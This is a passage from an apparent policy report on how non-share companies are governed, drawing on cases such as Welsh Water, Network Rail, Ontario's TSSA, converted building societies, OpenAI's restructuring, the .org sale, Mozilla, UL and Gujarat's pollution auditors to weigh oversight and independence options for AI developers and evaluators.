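Welsh Water's service has recently been poor. Ofwat, the economic regulator, put the company in the lowest of three performance categories for both 2022–23 and 2023–24. Anglian Water and Southern Water, which have shareholders, were in the same category in both years, while several other companies with shareholders did better. Natural Resources Wales, the environmental regulator, gave Welsh Water two stars out of four for 2022, 2023 and 2024. In May 2025 a court fined Welsh Water £1.35 million for more than 800 breaches of its sewage permits.

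The most telling failure was that Welsh Water spent five years understating how much its pipes leaked and how much water its customers used. In March 2024 Ofwat concluded that the company had misled customers and regulators, and blamed serious failures of governance and management oversight. Welsh Water had to provide about £40 million for its customers' benefit.

Having shareholders does not prevent this kind of failure. Southern Water concealed problems at its sewage works between 2010 and 2017, and in 2019 Ofwat imposed a £126 million package on it, mostly rebates to customers. Southern's case was probably worse, because the concealment was deliberate. Together, the two cases give little reason to think shareholders or members are good at catching false figures.

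Welsh Water said that an internal review had found the problem and that it had then told Ofwat, which investigated and secured the payment. The members could have removed directors at any time in those five years, but they had received the same wrong figures as everyone else. Estimating leakage takes specialists, because nobody can measure most leaks directly. A volunteer who met the directors a few times a year had little chance of noticing the error, so the company's staff and the regulator deserve most of the credit for correcting it.

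Ofwat already had some authority over how the board worked. According to Welsh Water's *Governance*, the company's licence has required it since 2019 to follow the regulator's principles on leadership, transparency and governance. The misreporting continued after that change, so the requirement alone did not produce accurate figures.

A penalty also has less force in a company without shareholders. Southern Water's owners become poorer when it gives rebates, and they may demand new managers. Welsh Water already keeps its surpluses for customers, so when it provides £40 million, customers receive roughly £30 each and lose about the same amount from reserves or future investment. Its managers suffer only if someone cuts their bonuses or dismisses them. Members could make a difference here because they vote on pay policy and directors.

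### Network Rail's hundred members

Network Rail's members had a harder job, partly because the company inherited a failed railway. Its predecessor, Railtrack, had shareholders and took over Britain's tracks, signals and stations in 1996. By May 1997 Railtrack was £700 million behind on investment and maintenance, but its shares rose from £3.80 to a peak of £17.68 in November 1998, according to *The Role of Non-Share Capital Corporations in Providing Essential Public Services*. Managers concentrated on the company's valuable property and left repairs to subcontractors, so they knew little about the work or its quality.

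In October 2000 a cracked rail broke under a train at Hatfield, north of London, killing four people. Railtrack imposed speed limits across the network while it looked for similar cracks, and its costs rose sharply. The government put it into administration, a form of insolvency, a year later. Network Rail, a company limited by guarantee, took over in 2002.

The new company had a little over 100 members. Industry members came from train operators and other rail businesses, and public members were private individuals. *The Role of Non-Share Capital Corporations in Providing Essential Public Services* gives 40 industry members and 60 public ones, while The Independent's *Passengers sought to challenge Network Rail* gives the reverse. Members approved the directors, the auditors and changes to the constitution, much as shareholders would. But the directors chose the candidates for the board,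 and the company selected the members.

At New Year 2008, Network Rail's engineering work finished late and disrupted services for thousands of passengers, for which the rail regulator fined the company £14 million. Lord Berkeley wrote to his 117 fellow members, urging them to force through a change in how the company was governed. Accountancy Age's *Network Rail governance shake-up urged* reports that he saw a "democratic deficit" because the company chose the members who were supposed to control it. Network Rail replied that its selection process was vigorous and attracted people of high calibre.

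A review by the accountants KPMG that year found that the members disagreed about what they were for. First Economics thought this understandable, because shareholders in an ordinary company know that they want to make money, but nobody had told Network Rail's members which values to apply when they voted. Some wanted better punctuality, for example, and others lower costs, so a director could satisfy one group while failing the other. Many people in the industry also doubted that the members had the expertise or organisation to discipline the board.

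First Economics reasonably argued that most of Network Rail's problems were not the members' fault. Train operators could not switch to another network, and the government guaranteed the company's debts, so managers faced no financial consequences for overspending. The guarantee also removed lenders as supervisors, because they could expect the state to repay them whatever the managers did. Glas Cymru's lenders could lose their money, so they demanded strict promises from the company.

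The consultants opposed adding a supervisory board, because a narrow interest group might take control of it. They preferred to give members a written mission statement, publish the board's minutes and perhaps let customers and funders nominate some directors. Their example was one nominee each from the British and Scottish transport departments, the train companies, the freight operators and the passengers' watchdog. That would have made Network Rail's board more like NAV CANADA's. The British transport department already had the right to appoint a director but had chosen not to use it.

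### What the members tried and what changed

Network Rail later removed its industry members. This ended a conflict of interest, since some of them worked for the company's customers, but it also removed many of the members who understood railways. The Independent reported that Network Rail then advertised for 15 new public members to replace people whose three-year terms had ended.

The public members became more active. In January 2014 they published their first annual report, summarised in CILT(UK)'s *Network Rail’s public members publishes first annual report* (2014). They said they had helped to address what they called systematic under-reporting of injuries and other safety incidents among workers and contractors. Network Rail had carried out internal reviews and was acting on the recommendations. This is the best evidence that the members did useful work, though it is their own account.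 The rail industry's safety body had already exposed the under-reporting in 2011, so the members were pressing for a remedy to a known problem.

In early 2012 Justine Greening, the Transport Secretary, said that she would attend a meeting of Network Rail's members and vote against a bonus plan for its executives. Her department was one member among many, and the others could have outvoted her, but the executives gave up their bonuses before the vote. Her influence presumably came more from the billions of pounds her government provided than from her vote.

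In September 2014 the Office for National Statistics moved Network Rail into the public sector, after new European accounting rules changed how it judged whether a government controlled a company. This added more than £30 billion of the company's debt to the official public debt and gave ministers a strong reason to take closer control. The following June, with several electrification projects late and far over budget, the government announced that it would end the public members' role, and the Transport Secretary later became the company's only member.

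The government now openly uses the influence it always had as guarantor. Network Rail says that its chief executive answers to Parliament for public money and its board answers to the Secretary of State. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2026* (2026) reports that the transport department ran the process that appointed Richard George as chair in February 2026, and that the Secretary of State approved longer terms for two other directors. Network Rail's *Our board* also lists a "special director" from UK Government Investments, the body that looks after the state's shareholdings.

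An AI developer with government-guaranteed loans might follow the same path. Its members could elect the directors for years, but after a costly failure the government would want control to match the risk it carried. That might be good for safety, but founders who promised independence from the state should not rely on members to preserve it.

### Ontario's safety inspector

The Technical Standards and Safety Authority (TSSA) is closer to an AI evaluation body, because it inspects other companies' equipment. Ontario's government set it up in 1997 to regulate elevators, amusement rides, boilers, and businesses that store or transport fuel. It is a non-share company funded by fees from the businesses it regulates.

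Thirteen directors run the TSSA. Its members elect seven and the responsible minister appoints six, according to TSSA's *Board Charter* (2023), though a committee of the board nominates the candidates for election. The minister also names the chair, according to the Ontario Public Appointments Secretariat's *Technical Standards and Safety Authority*. The charter, which dates from 2014, required at least three directors with work experience in the regulated industries, but by 2022 the minimum had been replaced by a maximum of four (TSSA, 2022). TSSA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2022) also bars employees of those industries' trade associations from the board.

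In December 2018 Ontario's auditor general, Bonnie Lysyk, published a damning audit of the TSSA, whose governance looks strong on paper, with elected directors, government appointees and a minister above them. She reported in *TSSA Lacks Effective Licensing and Inspection Processes Required to Protect Public Safety* (2018) that the share of elevators and escalators failing their inspection had risen from 75% to 82% in five years. The TSSA had repeatedly prosecuted one large maintenance company, which paid more than C$1 million in fines, but 93% of that company's inspected elevators in the regions concerned still failed in 2018.

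Some of the TSSA's inspections could hardly have found a problem. Employers of the technicians who install furnaces and water heaters chose which jobs it checked. Over eight years, the TSSA had received reports of about 2,500 carbon monoxide releases, with 14 deaths, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Technical Standards and Safety Authority* (2018). Instead of inspecting oil and gas pipelines, the TSSA read the operators' own inspection records once every five years. It also renewed the licences of more than 300 elevators that it had shut down as unsafe, because its licensing and inspection systems were separate and nobody compared their records.

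The TSSA's chief safety and risk officer was responsible for independently reviewing its safety work. The officer's contract described the duties vaguely and allowed at most 60 days of work a year, at C$1,800 a day. The Auditor General of Ontario found no record that the officer had carried out any review (*Technical Standards and Safety Authority*, 2020).

The audit blamed the TSSA's management processes and the ministry, which had not collected enough information to know what the TSSA inspected or how well. It did not single out the members or the make-up of the board. Still, thirteen directors, the members who elected seven of them and a minister with extensive powers had left these problems in place. The auditors found the problems by checking for themselves. They went out with inspectors, who used no checklists. They also returned to shops that the TSSA had ordered to stop selling mislabelled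 goods and could still buy half of the items.

The audit got a quicker response than Network Rail's members ever did. The TSSA's chief executive accepted the need for change on the day of the audit, in *Statement by Bonnie Rose* (Rose, 2018), and a minister promised more oversight of pipelines (National Observer, 2018). By September 2020 the TSSA and the ministry had fully carried out 28 of the auditor's 42 recommended actions and were working on another 12. The TSSA had hired a new safety officer with clearer duties, and supervisors had begun to check samples of each inspector's reports after inspections. Previously they had accompanied inspectors on visits and given nearly every inspector almost perfect scores.

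An 82% failure rate does not mean that 82% of Ontario's elevators were dangerous. The TSSA reviewed its records in late 2019 and concluded that most of the faults behind the failures were administrative or not high-risk. That was the inspector's own assessment, but it is plausible, since many elevators had failed because required maintenance was late.

### Members who cannot judge a model

Suppose an AI developer without shareholders has 60 unpaid members. Tests show that its new model gives useful help with making a chemical weapon, and the government classifies the detailed results. The directors add safeguards, judge them good enough and approve the release. None of the members has the security clearance to see the detailed results, and perhaps five could follow the evidence if they saw it.

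The 60 members could judge whether the directors kept their promises, though it would be unreasonable to expect them to judge whether the model is safe. If the company's constitution required two outside evaluators to confirm the safeguards before a release, a retired teacher could ask whether both had done so. This rule would follow First Economics' suggestion of a mission statement, but would be precise enough to vote on. A vague mission statement such as "Develop AI responsibly" would leave the members as confused as Network Rail's.

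The directors should not choose the members who ask these questions. Outside bodies such as a scientific academy, a consumer organisation and a medical association could each appoint a share of the members, or they could control a panel that appoints them. Members who were all AI experts might be too close to the industry they were meant to watch. If 12 of the 60 members were independent specialists, they could explain the evidence to the others but would not have enough votes to control the company.

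Those members would then need information that the executives had not selected. The TSSA must give its minister timely information on any matter the minister asks about, and must give its safety officer whatever records the job requires. An AI developer could grant its members similar rights and have outside evaluators report to them directly. For classified results, three members could obtain clearance, read the full report and tell the others whether the directors' summary was fair. The British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee similarly sees secret material and reports to the other members of Parliament. The company's other 57 members would have to trust the three, so the members rather than the board should choose them. The government could still refuse a clearance, which would give it some influence over who supervised the company.

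Access would be of little use without people to do the reading, as the TSSA's part-time safety officer discovered. If 60 members each gave four days a year, they would provide 240 days of work, about as much as one full-time employee. A developer with billions in revenue could easily afford to give them a staff of, say, four, including a specialist in evaluating models. The members should hire these people and control their budget, so that the chief executive can't respond to an awkward report by cutting the office that wrote it.

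The members also need to be able to remove a director without needing a majority they are unlikely to reach. The TSSA's rules require a special resolution, which in Ontario normally takes two-thirds of the votes, so 40 of the 60 members would have to agree if everyone voted. Under British company law, 31 would be enough, and three members, 5% of the total, could demand a meeting. But the directors would have three weeks to call the meeting and could schedule it for up to four weeks after that. By then the model might have been on sale for more than a month, so removing directors is too slow to stop a bad release, though it can punish one. A faster power would help, such as letting a quarter of the members demand an outside review before the release goes ahead. Directors might object, with some reason, that 15 nervous members could then delay every model, so the review would need a short deadline.

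Members' terms should be long enough for them to learn the job but give them no reason to please whoever reappoints them. Network Rail's three-year terms would be rather short for a member who spent the first year waiting for clearance and learning how evaluations work. A single term of five or six years would be better, with a fifth or a sixth of the members leaving each year. Technical knowledge goes out of date quickly in AI, so the members' staff would have to keep them up to date.

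Even well-equipped members would work best alongside a regulator or public auditor. At Welsh Water and the TSSA, an outside body with legal powers established what had gone wrong and insisted on a remedy. Members can use such findings as grounds to dismiss a director, even when a regulator has no power over the board. An AI developer's members would usually have no official findings, because most governments do not yet inspect models in this way. They would have to rely on evaluators to whom the developer had given access, and would need to know who paid those evaluators and who could end their contracts.

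## Does a ban on distributing profits prevent commercial drift?

Even if members don't watch it closely, a distribution ban might keep a company to its purpose, because the people in charge cannot take the profits from abandoning it. But a company can drift far from its purpose without breaking the ban. It can convert into a company with shareholders, move its business into a subsidiary that has them, or sell its main asset to a commercial buyer. It can also keep its form but come to depend so heavily on one payer that its managers are afraid to lose the contract.

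### Building societies whose members voted for a windfall

British building societies take in savings and lend them to home buyers, and both savers and borrowers are members. For most of their history the societies kept their surpluses as reserves, and a member who closed an account took no share of those reserves. The Building Societies Act 1986 allowed a society to become a bank with shareholders if enough of its members agreed, and to give its members shares in the bank.

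Abbey National was the first building society to convert into a shareholder-owned company, in July 1989. It gave each member 100 free shares, worth £130 at the flotation price. Later offers were much larger. In 1997 Halifax gave qualifying members at least 200 shares, worth more than £1,400 when trading began, and Northern Rock gave 500, worth more than £2,000. Much of that value came from reserves that earlier generations of members had built up.

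Members had a clear financial reason to accept. Suppose a society has a million members and reserves of £1 billion. A member who votes to convert it might receive £1,000 at once. If it stays mutual, she might save £30 a year through better interest rates, and only while she remains a customer. Some people, whom the newspapers called carpetbaggers, opened accounts at several societies in the hope of a windfall. At Bradford & Bingley the directors wanted to remain mutual, but the members had the power to overrule them and did so in 1999, when they voted for a member's proposal to convert.

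| Society | Became a listed bank | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989 | Santander bought it in 2004 |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997 | Santander bought it in 2008 |
| Halifax | 1997 | Merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001; Lloyds took over the group in 2009 |
| Woolwich | 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Northern Rock | 1997 | The government nationalised it in February 2008 |
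| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | The government nationalised it in September 2008 and sold its branches and savings business to Santander |

Conversion also freed the new banks from a rule that building societies must raise at least half of their funds from members. In *Reflections on Northern Rock* (2009), the economist Hyun Song Shin describes how one of them, Northern Rock, grew from £17 billion of assets in 1998 to £113 billion in 2007, mostly with money from financial markets. By then ordinary savers supplied only 23% of its funding. When the markets stopped lending that summer, the bank had to ask the Bank of England for help, and savers queued to take their money out.

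Building societies that stayed mutual could still get into trouble. Nationwide had to absorb two weakened societies in 2008, and the Dunfermline failed in 2009. But no mutual society collapsed on the scale of Northern Rock or Halifax's parent company.

The societies could not share out their reserves unless they converted, and many members valued that exception more than the society itself. Canada's default rule, which divides a body's remaining assets equally among its members when it is wound up, could tempt an evaluation body's members in the same way.

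### OpenAI's subsidiary

OpenAI's nonprofit never became an ordinary company. It set up a business underneath itself, and the business outgrew it.

In 2015 OpenAI was only a nonprofit, whose directors chose their own successors. According to OpenAI (2024), it had no products or revenue and raised $137 million in cash donations. Elon Musk, a co-founder, gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that in early 2018 he proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. His co-founders refused, and he left the board. Musk had supplied more than a quarter of the cash, but the directors held the legal power, and the founders who opposed him prevailed. This outcome strongly supports the case for companies without shares.

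By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence, which donors were not going to provide. So it created OpenAI LP, a partnership that could pay investors and staff a limited return. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

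On paper, the nonprofit had very tight control. It owned the company that managed the partnership. Only a minority of its directors could hold a stake in the business, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (2024), the nonprofit law specialists Aprill, Loui and Horwitz compare the arrangement to wearing both a belt and suspenders. Investors signed documents advising them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

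OpenAI's work changed anyway. In 2019 it thought it could create the most value by "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". By 2020 it had concluded that it needed revenue to raise more capital, and it built its first product. Microsoft had invested $1 billion by then and more than $13 billion by 2024, without a seat on the nonprofit's board, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. Investors got a more commercial company even though the directors still held all the legal power.

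In November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, and the company announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board (OpenAI 2023). Three days later nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned (Fan and Nguyen 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Altman returned on 22 November, though at first without a board seat. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

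OpenAI's board had the legal authority to remove Altman, but he prevailed with the support of the staff and Microsoft. The ban on distributing profits had worked inside the nonprofit, whose independent directors held no equity. It did not apply to the for-profit subsidiary, where nearly everyone whose cooperation the directors needed stood to gain from the business.

Investors then wanted the limits on their returns removed. In late 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* cites reports that investors in two funding rounds could demand back $26.6 billion if the nonprofit kept control past certain deadlines. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would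 hold shares in the corporation and do charitable work in health care, education and science.

The directors had the power to propose this, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have blocked it. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The company still planned to remove the limits on investors' returns, as investors had wanted.

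The price was also in dispute. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by campaigners who opposed the plan, cites January 2025 reports that valued the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. That year Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI turned him down (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*). When the restructuring closed in October, the nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. Much of the increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation, but the nonprofit's percentage also went up.

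The attorneys general obtained twenty commitments in October, but the nonprofit's mission, which previously outranked profit in everything, now does so only on safety and security. Holders of two-thirds of the company's shares can also remove up to a third of the directors in any year. Not For Private Gain considered the outcome much better than the 2024 plan but a "significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's earlier control.

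Investors gained the most from the removal of the cap. If the investor's $10 million stake had grown to $3 billion, the old rules would have sent $2 billion of it to the nonprofit. Under the new rules, the investor keeps it all, and the nonprofit benefits only through its own shares.

The nonprofit is now much richer but somewhat weaker. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with assets of $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report on the nonprofit's tax filing. It gave away about $41 million that year, a tiny fraction of its wealth, though it had held the new shares for only two months.

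### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Musk sued OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman, Altman and Microsoft for as much as $134 billion, accusing them of "stealing a charity". On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland rejected his claims because he had sued too late. It found that any harm to him had happened before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure.

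The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict. Musk said he would appeal. Fortune reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be hard, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

The case therefore leaves largely open whether a charity may do what OpenAI did. It suggests that donors are unreliable guards against slow drift. A donor who sues early has little evidence, but may miss the deadline for suing by waiting until the change is obvious. Musk also ran a competing developer, so even a strong complaint from him looked self-interested.

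Attorneys general can keep monitoring a company after a deal closes. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, November 2026) reported that Delaware's Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a year after approving its restructuring.

### The attempt to sell .org

Since 2003 a nonprofit called the Public Interest Registry has kept the master list of internet addresses that end in .org, which many charities use. The registry belongs to the Internet Society, another nonprofit, and has long supplied most of its income. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion.

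The distribution ban was no obstacle to the sale, because no trustee would have received any of the money. It would have become an endowment for the Internet Society's work. The trustees had a respectable argument for this, since an endowment would have freed them from relying on a single business. The holders of about ten million .org addresses would have borne the cost. Each extra dollar on the annual fee would have brought the new owner about $10 million a year, and charities would have found it hard to leave because a new address means changing their website, email and printed leaflets.

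The sale failed because ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, did not consent to it. The registry runs .org under a contract with ICANN that required ICANN's consent to a change of control. Charities and internet campaigners protested for months. Ethos offered to limit price rises for eight years and to set up a council to protect users. In April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who oversaw ICANN because it is a Californian charity, urged it to refuse.

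ICANN's board withheld its consent two weeks later. It objected to replacing a registry that had a public purpose with one that would have to serve its investors, and to the $360 million of debt the registry would have had to carry. It also thought the proposed council was untested.

ICANN might well have approved the sale without the attorney general's letter. It had removed the limit on .org prices only months before the sale, over many objections, and it postponed its decision several times.

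### Mozilla and its largest customer

The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit, owns the company that makes the Firefox web browser. The foundation has no outside shareholders, and it exists partly to stop a few large companies from dominating the internet. Google pays Mozilla to make Google Search the default in Firefox. In May 2025 Mozilla's chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, testified that Firefox brought in about 90% of the company's revenue and that about 85% of this came from Google, so Google supplied roughly three-quarters of the total.

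Muhlheim testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google. A judge had ruled in August 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine in browsers such as Firefox. The government wanted to ban such payments, and Muhlheim warned that a ban could put Firefox out of business. Mozilla, which was founded to keep the web open, was therefore asking the court to let a monopolist keep paying it. In September 2025 the judge allowed the payments but banned exclusive contracts.

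Mozilla's position was not hypocritical, because Firefox is one of the few browsers that does not run on Google's or Apple's engine, and its collapse would also have reduced competition. There is also little sign that Google dictates what Mozilla builds. Firefox has blocked many advertising trackers by default since 2019, which goes against Google's interests as an advertising company. Mozilla also left Google for a deal with Yahoo in 2014, though it returned three years later.

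Mozilla depends on Google's payments, so it could not easily support the strongest remedy against Google, whatever its staff thought of the merits. Mozilla has also moved towards advertising as it looks for other income, and in 2024 it bought Anonym, a company that measures how well online advertisements work. A nonprofit that tries to stop depending on one large payer may have to become more commercial.

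### Underwriters Laboratories

The nearest precedent for a commercial AI evaluator is probably Underwriters Laboratories (UL). William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with money from insurers, who were losing a lot to electrical fires. Manufacturers pay UL to test their products and may put its mark on those that pass.

UL was a nonprofit for more than a century, but in 1943 a federal appeals court denied it a tax exemption because its work served insurers and manufacturers. In 1954 Congress added "testing for public safety" to the purposes that qualify for exemption. An American nonprofit that tested AI models could try to qualify under the same category.

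In 2012 UL moved its testing business into a for-profit subsidiary. In 2022 it split its activities under three names. UL Research Institutes studies safety, UL Standards & Engagement writes standards, and UL Solutions does testing for paying clients. The first two are nonprofits. UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024, after 33.8 million shares sold at $28 each.

The $946 million went to UL Standards & Engagement, which had owned the shares. It kept more than four-fifths of the company and, because its remaining shares carried ten votes each, about 98% of the votes. The nonprofit side also kept the research and the standards. UL had become a foundation-owned company, and outside investors could now profit from its tests.

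It is much harder to say whether the tests got worse, because there seems to be no published comparison of how UL-certified products performed before and after either change. A good comparison would follow the same kinds of product for some years before and after 2012, and compare their fires and recalls with those of products certified by CSA Group, a nonprofit, and Intertek, which has shareholders.

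UL also had problems as a nonprofit. In 1980 the owner of Federal Pacific Electric disclosed that the company had used deception to get UL's approval for its circuit breakers, which were in many American homes. Commercial pressure on UL also began well before 2012. From 1988 the federal workplace safety agency recognised competing laboratories, so a manufacturer that disliked UL's prices or delays could take its product elsewhere. The agency also audits the laboratories, and these audits may have done more for quality than the laboratories' form of ownership.

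The new structure creates a conflict of interest, because the nonprofit that writes the standards owns most of a company that earns money by testing against them. A standard that requires an extra test may make a product safer, but it also brings the company more fees. UL had the same conflict when it was a single nonprofit, but now that the company's shares are publicly traded, higher fees can also raise the value of the nonprofit's stake.

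### Do nonprofits provide better quality?

Nursing homes offer some of the best evidence, and they suit Hansmann's theory because many residents are too ill to judge their care or to move. In *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (2009), Vikram Comondore, P. J. Devereaux and colleagues reviewed 82 studies, most of them American, with data from 1965 to 2003. Every statistically significant difference favoured the nonprofit homes in 40 studies and the for-profit homes in three. The results of the rest were less consistent.

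The review then pooled the results for the four most common measures. Nonprofit homes had about 11% more staff or better-qualified staff. Their residents had 9% lower odds of having a pressure sore, which good nursing can often prevent. If 80 of every 1,000 residents in for-profit homes had sores, about 73 would in nonprofit homes. Nonprofits also used physical restraints slightly less, and government inspectors found slightly fewer faults in them, but those differences could be due to chance.

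That advantage is real but fairly small. It may not all come from being nonprofit, since nobody assigned residents to homes at random. Nonprofit homes may attract healthier or richer residents, or receive gifts that pay for extra nurses. Results also varied considerably between studies, so many for-profit homes must have been better than many nonprofit ones.

Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) studied drift more directly by comparing 237 American hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The converted hospitals' finances improved more, but changes in patient death rates and in quality of care on standard measures were similar in both groups. Conversion may affect quality less where regulators and insurers already measure quality closely.

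AI evaluation has no such measures yet, so the nonprofit form matters more there than it does for hospitals. The nursing home results are a reason to slightly prefer a nonprofit evaluator, other things being equal. They would not justify trusting an evaluator just because it is a nonprofit, since its clients, unlike a nursing home's residents, may want an easy test.

### Which defences would have worked

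An asset lock controls who gets the money, and it works best against members who want a windfall. Britain's community interest companies, introduced in 2005, have one by law. They may transfer assets to a charity or another locked company, but anyone else must pay full market value. The lock's weakness is that a buyer can still get the asset by paying a fair price. The proposed $1.135 billion sale of .org would probably have met this requirement, and OpenAI's 2024 plan might have too if the nonprofit had received enough shares.

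Denying members any gain is simpler, and it directly removes their motive to convert. From November 1997 Nationwide, the largest remaining building society, required new members to promise any windfall to charity, so that nobody would join just to get one. Existing members could still have kept theirs, and in 1998 they came close to voting for conversion. Nationwide is still a building society. This method is of little use at an organization without members, such as OpenAI. The equivalent for OpenAI would have been to deny staff and investors any share in its subsidiary, and so give up most of its funding.

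Requiring an organization to return its assets to the state if it closes, as NAV CANADA must, also removes the windfall. But the rule applies only on closure, and neither OpenAI nor the Internet Society closed anything. For an AI developer, the rule could even give officials who wanted its models a reason to let the company fail.

A veto can cover transactions that do not dissolve the company. The Canadian government has one over material changes to NAV CANADA's structure, and ICANN's right of consent served the same purpose for .org. Much depends on who holds the veto. A government may want a favour from the company, and ICANN had seemed fairly unconcerned about .org prices. The holder should have no money at stake and be required to publish its reasons, because public attention seems to have made ICANN more willing to use its veto.

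Attorneys general can act without any clause in the company's constitution, so they are the main defence for charities whose founders did not plan ahead. But they act slowly, and they bargain with the organisations they investigate. California's attorney general spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's plans and, as the office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) puts it, "secured concessions". Attorneys general may also have few charitable assets to protect in a fee-funded company that is not a charity. According to the Future of Life Institute, Nevada lets its attorney general sue a public benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, but Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, does not.

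| Case | Would an asset lock have blocked it? | Most effective defence |
|---|---|---|
| Building societies | Yes, if it had covered conversion | Denying members any gain |
| OpenAI's 2019 subsidiary | No | An outside veto over profit rights in subsidiaries |
| OpenAI's 2024 plan | Not if the price was fair | The attorneys general, who saved the nonprofit's control but not the profit caps |
| Sale of .org | No | ICANN's veto, with pressure from an attorney general |
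| Mozilla's dependence on Google | No | None of the five |
| UL's share offering | No | An outside veto, if its holder had objected |

Mozilla needed a different kind of rule, such as a limit on how much of its income could come from one payer. Adopting such a limit late is expensive. Suppose an organisation receives $600 million a year, including $460 million from one company, and then decides that no payer may supply more than a fifth of its income. It could keep only $35 million of that company's money alongside its other $140 million, so its income would fall by 71%. An organisation that adopted the limit at the start would grow more slowly but would never face that cut.

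A new evaluation body could put most of these defences in its constitution when it is founded, and would lose little by doing so. Its members would give up any claim on its assets, and an outside body would have to approve a conversion, a sale of its tests or the issue of shares in a subsidiary. A developer would lose much more by adopting the same protection, because it could block investment. For example, OpenAI could not have raised its first billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019 under a veto strict enough that it might have prevented commercial drift.

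## Can an evaluator be independent of the companies that pay for it?

An evaluation body could adopt all of these defences and its staff could still fear the companies they examine. Having no shareholders removes one conflict of interest, because nobody owns a stake that rises in value when clients are happy. But a developer may still fund the evaluator, decide which models and documents it sees, cut passages from its report, and later hire the people who wrote it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies.

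The conflict over payment is much older than AI, and economists have tested a remedy for it on factories in India.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its water and air, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

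These safeguards did little good. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test new rules for third-party pollution audits. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each plant in this group an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the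 auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new rules cut the share of false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them. This suggests that the old system made ordinary firms dishonest, and that replacing a few bad firms would not have fixed the problem.

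The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most. They had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, but they probably depend on one another. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money and still take bribes. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone checks the work. And an auditor assigned at random still has to cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the samples.

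Rechecking would be easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can store the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested and a second evaluator can run the same tests on it, whereas the pollution from a chimney changes from day to day. Rechecking would quickly expose an evaluator that had made up its results, but it would be less useful against one that hadn't tried very hard, since two honest teams can get different results from the same model. Gujarat's auditors also had legal limits to measure against. With AI, according to what Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR, it is very difficult to make sure a result is informative outside the settings of the test.

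### Hospitals that choose their inspector

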